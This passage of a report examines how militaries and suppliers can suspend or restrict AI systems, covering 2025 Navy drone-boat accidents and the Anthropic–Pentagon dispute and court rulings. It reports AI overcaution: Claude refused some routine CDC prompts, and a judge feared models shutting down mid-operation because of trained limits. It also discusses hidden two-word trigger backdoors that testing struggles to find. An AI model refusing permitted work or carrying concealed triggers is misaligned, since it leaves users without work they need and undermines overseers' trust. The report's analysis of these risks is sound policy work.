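Several officials can stop a system, each for a different reason. The times in the table are rough estimates of how fast an order could take effect and do not come from official rules.

| Who | Usual trigger | What they can stop | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme office | A fault in tests or in reports from ships | New installations and updates | Hours to halt a release, weeks to supply a fix |
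| Safety authority | An accident or a newly found hazard | Use that relies on the old safety assessment | A day or so in urgent cases |
| Official who granted cybersecurity authorisation | An intrusion or an unrepaired flaw | Connection to military networks | Hours |
| Type commander, who mans, trains and equips all ships of one kind | A run of accidents or poor training | Use by all those ships | Hours |
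| Defence secretary or minister | Deaths, public concern or advice from below | Use by every service | Hours after deciding, but often the last to hear |

Deciding to suspend a system usually takes longer than sending the order. A V-22 Osprey crashed off Japan on 29 November 2023, killing eight airmen. The American services grounded the whole fleet a week later, when early findings suggested that a part had failed, and let it fly again the following March. Ministers tend to act when the harm is already public. In November 2025 a British minister asked the army to pause training in its Ajax armoured vehicles after about 30 soldiers reported symptoms from noise and vibration. Neither case involved AI, but shared software makes the same choice harder. Suspending the patrol vessel's recogniser would affect every vessel that carries it on the same day, so an enemy who could provoke a false alarm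 about the software might take 30 vessels off patrol without attacking them.

A silent vessel also receives the order late. If the patrol vessel checks for messages every two hours and misses one in 20, an order to stop has a 95% chance of arriving within two hours and a 99.75% chance within four, as long as nobody is jamming the signal.

### Using a suspended system in an emergency

Suppose a type commander suspends automatic missile defence after a false shot on another ship, and missiles then come over the horizon towards a destroyer. The suspension can't remove the destroyer's right to defend itself, so its captain could probably justify switching the system back on, but would have to report it at once.

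A captain has a weaker case for overriding a restriction when other people bear the risk. If officials cut off a program because an enemy may have broken into it, a captain who reconnects it could spread the intrusion to other ships. A captain who sent a patrol vessel through fishing grounds on suspended navigation software would be risking fishermen's lives to monitor an area of sea. Directive 3000.09 gives captains no emergency exception of their own, and nobody could obtain its waiver for urgent need while missiles are incoming.

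Whoever suspends a system could remove much of the doubt about what is still allowed by specifying it in the order. The order might forbid all use, allow use only if an operator confirms each action, or allow automatic use only against incoming missiles.

### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

The US Navy had two accidents with uncrewed boats off California within a few weeks in 2025. In the first, on 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention. According to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, the Navy command responsible said a preliminary investigation had found an "inadvertent command" to the engine. It did not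 say whether a person or a malfunction had sent the command. The Navy ended the test early, held a safety stand-down for everyone taking part and began adding safety procedures.

The second accident came in July, during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and another ran into it while officials were trying to fix a software fault. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision Off California* (The Maritime Executive, 2025) describes footage of a black boat approaching at high speed, hitting a wave and riding over the foredeck of a drifting grey one. One boat was from Saronic and the other was a Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot speedboat from BlackSea Technologies. Reuters, which published the video in August 2025, also identified the vessel in the June accident as BlackSea's.

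A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from a mixture of software failures and human error. Some of the problems were in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Testing can miss this kind of fault when one company builds the boat and another writes the software that commands it, because each product may pass its own tests even if the two interpret a lost or repeated command differently. The account rests on one anonymous source, who did not say which kind of error mattered more in each accident. The Navy and both boatbuilders declined to comment.

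The Defense Innovation Unit had bought technology for the tests. After the collision, it indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, one of the autonomy software suppliers, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. Pentagon officials also put the Navy's buying unit for such boats under review after a series of setbacks. The Navy had already dismissed the unit's admiral over a separate complaint.

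### Did withdrawal work?

Stopping the boats locally worked well in June. The people running the exercise ended it and changed their procedures, but their stand-down covered only that exercise, and the July collision happened within weeks. It isn't publicly known whether the July team had heard what went wrong in June.

The contract pause is less convincing as a safety measure. Pausing a contract stops payments and new work, possibly including work on a fix, but boats that already have the software can keep running it. Reuters did not report that L3Harris's software was controlling either boat in the collision, or that anyone had suspended the GARC itself. The Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea, which was building dozens of boats a month.

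Later in 2025 the Navy put a single executive in charge of buying its robotic systems, according to GAO's *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (2026). GAO had finished its audit three months before the first accident, so its criticisms of Navy leadership do not explain either one. The Navy has also created a specialist job for enlisted sailors who work with robotic vessels, which may reduce operator error.

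By March 2026, GARC drone boats were patrolling in the conflict with Iran. In *Exclusive-US deploys uncrewed drone boats in conflict with Iran*, Jeans (2026) cites the Pentagon as saying they had logged more than 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles. Their average speed was therefore about five knots, well below the advertised 22 knots, so the patrols are poor evidence about collisions at high speed. Jeans also reports, citing a source briefed on the matter, that another GARC had recently stopped working in a failed test in the Middle East. The Pentagon declined to discuss the setbacks.

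On 17 July 2026 a Navy unit drove a GARC with an explosive warhead into the hulk of the USS Peleliu off Hawaii, blowing a large hole at the waterline, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026). Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reported that US forces used three of Saronic's larger Corsair boats the same month to strike an Iranian naval base, the first American use of sea drones in combat. Both makers' boats had gone from a collision to wartime use in about a year. Engineers may well have corrected the faults in between, but no published finding shows what they changed. The accidents happened during trials, when boats are close to their engineers and easy to recall. Boats already on patrol in a war would be much harder to withdraw.

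### The September 2026 instruction on mission software

The Department of War's instruction *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026) took effect on 8 September 2026. It covers nearly all of the department's software, from code built into weapons to office services, and treats testing as continuous rather than as a final check. Independent testers are to accept automated test results if they are realistic enough, which could shorten the retests described above.

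The instruction encourages programmers to use AI and sets conditions for its use. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that a person must review and approve any AI-written change to a function critical to safety or security. Developers must treat such code as "unverified input" and remain fully accountable for it. They must also record the models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test the software, much as they already list its components. If a coding model is later found to insert a particular fault, officials could use these records to find every program it had worked on. MeriTalk adds that AI tools for the department's proprietary software need formal authorisation, and that their suppliers must promise not to train outside models on government data.

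The quality of human approval depends on how much time reviewers have. Engineers made more than 100,000 lines of changes to the X-62A's flight-critical software. At 200 lines an hour, one reviewer would need 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks, to read 100,000 lines. A programme that uses AI to write code faster but hires no more reviewers will either lose the time it saved while waiting for reviews or review the code less thoroughly.

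The instruction does not cover software funded from research and prototype budgets until it enters acquisition or operational use, so it might not cover boats in early trials, like those off California. The approval rule concerns code that AI has written, so it probably does not apply to retraining the patrol vessel's recogniser, which changes its fitted numbers without any AI writing code. A more relevant provision requires each part of the department to check an AI system's performance against benchmarks before deployment and to keep monitoring it in use. That would help only if the benchmarks include the boats the vessel actually meets.

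### Recording accidents and near misses

The US services sort accidents by injury and cost. The worst group, Class A, covers deaths, permanent total disabilities and damage above a few million dollars. In October 2026 the Navy reported its highest number of Class A accidents in the air and at sea for ten years (Ceder, 2026, *US Navy reports highest number of Class A aviation, afloat mishaps*). The capsizing in June 2025 would probably rank well below Class A, since the captain needed no treatment and the boat was small. A recogniser that mislabels a warship as a trawler causes no damage until somebody acts on the label, so a reporting system based on damage may never record the error.

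Civil aviation deliberately collects reports of such events. Since 1976, American pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report their own mistakes and near misses to NASA in confidence. NASA removes the names and shares the reports, and the regulator generally does not penalise an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. Military aviation has confidential schemes too. Military AI appears to have no public equivalent, and outsiders depend on databases compiled from press reports. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1561* records the June accident as news outlets reported it. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) attributes both accidents to software glitches and omits the human error that Reuters' source described.

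In August 2024 a recreational boat hit a 16-foot uncrewed research vessel on Lake Erie. The vessel's remote pilot was working from home, its cameras were off, and a "hold mode" was keeping it in place, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil accidents, found that the vessel was too hard to see and poorly monitored. It told the maker to make the design more visible and the Coast Guard to write national standards for such craft. Any navy could use those findings, but the board published them only in October 2026, 26 months after the collision, as Schuler (2026) reported in *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*. A supplier that retrains a model four times a year would have released eight new versions in that time.

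Near misses can supply evidence sooner than collisions. Suppose 30 patrol vessels each have ten close encounters a week, the software fails to give way in one encounter out of 1,000, and the other crew avoids a collision in nine out of ten of those failures. The fleet would see a failure about every three weeks but a collision only about every eight months. Each near-miss report would need to include the software version, the sensor recordings and what the operator did. The fleet would also have to count uneventful encounters to work out the failure rate.

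## Can the supplier restrict or switch off the AI?

A supplier can limit its AI through the contract, the way it trains or programs the software, and services the customer still needs after delivery. Whether it can switch the AI off depends mainly on where the software runs. A supplier that hosts a headquarters planning agent on its own servers could close the account in minutes. A supplier could not reach recognition software on a vessel keeping radio silence, so any limit there has to be built into the software before the vessel sails.

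### What a supplier controls after the sale

| Means of control | What the supplier can do | On a ship cut off from the network |
|---|---|---|
| Usage terms | Forbid certain uses, and sue or end the contract if the customer ignores them | The terms still bind the navy, but nothing aboard enforces them |
| Refusals trained into the model | Make the model decline certain requests | They work as usual, and the crew can't normally remove them |
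| Updates | Withhold repairs, or change behaviour in a new version | Nothing changes until somebody installs a new version |
| Licence | Let the software lapse | An expiry date stored aboard still works, and software that must check in with a server may stop because the link is down |
| Cloud access | Close the account | It makes no difference, because the ship has already lost the service |
| Repair engineers | Stop sending them | It makes no difference until something breaks |

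An expired licence can stop the AI from working, and this is easy to overlook. Suppose the patrol vessel's recogniser needs a new licence file every six months, and the fleet extends a patrol to seven. The recogniser would stop working for the last month, even though nobody at the company had decided to switch it off.

Trained refusals are mostly a feature of language models, and the boundary between what a model refuses and what it answers is not sharp. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, and Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. A disease agency's routine questions can easily resemble those of someone planning a biological attack. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Suppliers can also build limits into software with fixed rules. For example, a supplier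 could program navigation software to keep a ship out of certain waters, and that limit would hold even without a communications link.

A supplier whose employees operate a leased vessel can stop a patrol by telling them not to sail, even if it cannot switch off the AI.

### How Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out

The most public dispute over a supplier's powers concerns Anthropic's Claude, which is used in headquarters and intelligence systems and does not steer ships. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon has used a special version, Claude Gov, since March 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous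 warfare. This account relies largely on the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the federal court for the Northern District of California that sets out the facts the two sides did not dispute.

In autumn 2025, the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to accept a term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

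Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, and gave a different reason for each prohibition. He wrote that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. On surveillance, the company believed that AI allows kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. Amodei said the limits came from knowing how the models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and were not meant to second-guess how the military runs its operations. But Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", so better test results alone might not have settled the argument.

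According to Michael's sworn statement, Anthropic's leaders said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for permission to exceed a limit. This alarmed Michael, who described it as an approval role in operational decisions. The judge in San Francisco described it as an offer to allow exceptions. Staff could make such a call while planning an operation for the following week, but a crew with a minute to decide would not have time.

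Trust worsened after an Anthropic executive, talking to another Pentagon supplier, questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, in January, and Anthropic placed those reports in the court record, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use, and there is no evidence that Anthropic tried to stop it.

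On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

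Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic received them the following day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." A day later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Removing them was difficult. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a law review article, cites reports that US Central Command was still using Claude as its main AI tool during the strikes on Iran in March. Claude was built into Maven, Palantir's targeting and intelligence platform. No one has reported that Anthropic interfered with it, even at the height of the dispute. That is reassuring about Anthropic but weak evidence about suppliers in general, because Trump had threatened the company with criminal consequences if it did not help during the changeover.

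### The ruling in San Francisco

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts, because different laws governed them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin struck down the first. The law behind it, section 3252, concerns the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin held that this language covers hidden attacks, not a company that argues openly about contract terms. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public statements and had given it no chance to respond first.

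She found, on evidence that the government did not rebut, that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is on the Pentagon's systems, and cannot see what users ask it. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The model does not change by itself. To change it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test before anyone uses it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot intervene. The ban on autonomous warfare is only a contract term, which Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

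Most of this came from a statement by Anthropic's head of public-sector work. The statement is credible because the Pentagon had a strong reason to contradict it and did not, but no independent engineer confirmed it in court. Lin added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

### The ruling in Washington

The second designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. In April three judges of the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, as The Volokh Conspiracy reported in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September the same judges upheld it by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the decision, which is the leading one on a supplier's restrictions.

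This law is worded more broadly. It applies to "any person", not only an adversary, and besides sabotage it covers the risk that someone may extract data from a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted training a model to decline certain tasks as manipulating it, and held the supplier's motive irrelevant. RedState reported that Katsas had no reason to doubt that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but wrote that its manipulation of Claude was a "certainty" rather than a risk.

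This reading reflected a worry about what Katsas called the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models "shutting down unexpectedly" because of their restrictions and causing important operations to fail, according to Military Times. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, and it also pointed to past refusals that Anthropic had since resolved.

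The two courts considered different kinds of control. Lin focused on whether the company could interfere with a model already in service, and the evidence was that it could not. Katsas was concerned with what the company does before delivery. Trained refusals do pose the danger he described, because a ship's staff could first encounter one during an operation. But there is little published evidence that this has happened in military use. The refusals at the CDC occurred when a civilian agency was using the commercial model.

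Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, she disagreed with the majority over the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. The summary as printed has her arguing that Anthropic did fit the definition, but that was the majority's view, so a "not" is presumably missing.

Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words show which threats it had in mind. Anthropic's petition for a rehearing quotes the majority as taking "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Taken literally, that definition would cover a truck maker that limits an engine's speed. The law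 also required Hegseth to find that removing Claude was necessary and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. How much those conditions restrain a defence secretary depends on how closely judges check them, and this majority deferred to Hegseth.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the panel had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since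 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Neither side appears to have gone to the Supreme Court.

The second designation remains in force. Defence contractors should treat it as binding despite the San Francisco ruling, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

### What other AI companies accepted

Elon Musk's xAI quickly agreed to supply its model, Grok, without restrictions, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within about a day of Hegseth's announcement. It claimed to have kept three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions.

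OpenAI's published contract language is weaker than that. Its limit on autonomous weapons applies only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The main policy, Directive 3000.09, permits autonomous weapons after a senior review, and Hegseth can rewrite it. On surveillance, the contract rules out only "unconstrained monitoring" of private information. The critic in Lawfare concludes that these terms leave the Pentagon wide freedom. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but he had just lost the business to OpenAI.

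The wording of OpenAI's contract follows the government's rules, so a commander does not have to learn a separate set for each supplier. But this wording adds almost no protection if the government loosens those rules.

### The clause on supplier interference

The White House issued the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 in June 2026, after the designations and before the rulings. It does not mention Anthropic. It requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability to prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that troops depend on, without the government's knowledge and approval. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets this as a ban on "kill switches".

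Read strictly, the word "capability" means that a company's promise never to switch off its server is not enough, because the company could still do it. The software has to run where the company can't access it. But the memorandum allows agencies to comply "through contractual clauses or other means", so they may accept the promise.

The clause also covers cloud companies and any other firm in the supply chain. If Anthropic can't access a model but the data centre's owner can turn off the computer running it, a commercial entity can still shut the model down.

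The clause is less clear about limits that a supplier states openly. A model that refuses certain requests may "prevent use" of the system, but officials who knew about the refusals when they bought it arguably approved them. The clause therefore doesn't by itself require suppliers to accept all lawful uses. That requirement comes from Hegseth's order of 9 January.

The main penalty for repeated breaches is the loss of contracts, including subcontracts. Agency heads must report any exception to two presidential advisers within 30 days. Ending a contract punishes the supplier but does not restore a ship's software. Maven also shows how hard it can be for a force to stop using a model built into another system.

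Removing the supplier's control can also delay the response to a dangerous fault. Suppose the maker of the patrol vessel's recogniser discovers that it labels hospital ships as warships. With remote access, the company could disable that label at once on every connected vessel. Without it, the company has to warn the programme office and wait for the navy to act. The navy therefore needs an official who can receive such a warning at any hour and has the authority to suspend the recogniser.

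### Designs that satisfy the clause

The most effective measure is for the navy to keep a local copy of the model on its own computers, block any connection to the supplier, and install new versions itself after testing them. It can compute a digital fingerprint of the tested file and check before each patrol that the file aboard still matches. This works well for a recogniser, but a large language model may need more computing power than a small vessel can carry. The local copy then has to run in a military data centre, and the vessel loses access to it if the link fails. An enemy that captures the vessel can also obtain any copy aboard, so some suppliers may refuse to put their best models there.

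A copy is of limited use without the legal right to keep using it. The contract should include a licence that does not lapse during a dispute, and permission for another company to make repairs. The supplier could also deposit its source code, training data and tools with a neutral third party, who would hand them over if the supplier withdrew or went bankrupt. The navy can keep recognising the same boats with the finished model alone, but it needs the training data and skilled people to teach the model new ones.

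Having several suppliers, as NSPM-11 requires, helps only if the navy can switch between them. A second model is a poor backup if nobody has tested it with the ship's other software. Both models should use the same interface to the rest of the system, and crews should practise switching. This preparation takes time as well as money. A second navigation system would need another 60 days of failure-free encounters to support the 1-in-100 claim. The two products must also be independent, since one decision can stop both if they run in the same company's data centre.

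Tests can reveal some hidden restrictions. Engineers can disconnect the computer from every network, move its clock forward two years and see whether anything stops working. For a planning agent, they can submit realistic requests and count the refusals. If it refuses none of 299 requests, they can be 95% confident that it refuses fewer than 1 in 100 requests of that kind. A staff that makes 200 requests a day could still get an average of almost two refusals a day.

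A restriction that someone has deliberately hidden is much harder to find. If a model misbehaves only when two particular words from a vocabulary of 50,000 appear together, a tester would have to try up to about 1.25 billion pairs, which would take four years at ten a second. This is true of every supplier's model, and the government conceded in San Francisco that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in this respect than any other opaque AI. A navy can, however, keep a fallback that doesn't use the model, such as the sailor with a camera picture and a radar track.

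### Who should decide how the AI may be used?

The Pentagon's strongest argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a government and a court martial can try a commander, but neither has power over a software company's view of war. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, objects to the uncertainty that arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful military uses (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). Terms such as "autonomous warfare" add to the uncertainty. If a destroyer fires at a ship that Claude picked out from the patrol vessel's reports, lawyers could argue for months over whether the prohibition applied.

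Anthropic's strongest argument is about reliability. It trained the model and has seen it fail, and the Pentagon's test manual leaves out generative AI until test methods mature. A supplier that believes its product is unfit for a task has good reason to say so, and nobody would expect a maker of commercial engines to certify them for submarines. The Pentagon can answer that "all lawful uses" does not oblige it to use Claude in a weapon, and that any such weapon would still need testing and normally a review by senior officials. That answer would be more convincing if the Pentagon had published its overdue revision of Directive 3000.09.

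The effect of a restriction depends largely on when the supplier imposes it. If a supplier declares before the sale that its recogniser must not trigger automatic fire, the navy can accept the limit, plan around it or buy something else. If the supplier introduces the same limit through an update during a patrol, the crew loses a function it relies on, and someone may die before anyone can replace it. On the published evidence, Anthropic declared its two prohibitions in advance. They were in its terms from the start, and the Pentagon worked under them while granting the company high security clearances. The Pentagon had good grounds to reject those terms for future contracts. Treating the company as a security threat for having proposed them is much harder to justify, although the majority in Washington held that the law allows it.

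Labelling declared limits as a supply-chain risk may also make suppliers less open about them. CCIA, a trade association that backed Anthropic in court, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what counts as a risk. A company that fears exclusion might stop documenting its model's weaknesses, and testers would then have to find them on their own.

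Some conduct falls between the two cases. A model's training may make it refuse more than the supplier announced, as happened at the CDC. A supplier may also decline to renew a contract that ships depend on, which is its right but could leave them with an ageing model. Contracts can address both problems by requiring the supplier to list every built-in limit it knows of, correct any refusal outside that list, and give notice before it withdraws. The notice period should be at least as long as the navy needs to test and install a replacement. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove Claude, and a fleet that also had to refit 30 vessels would probably need longer.
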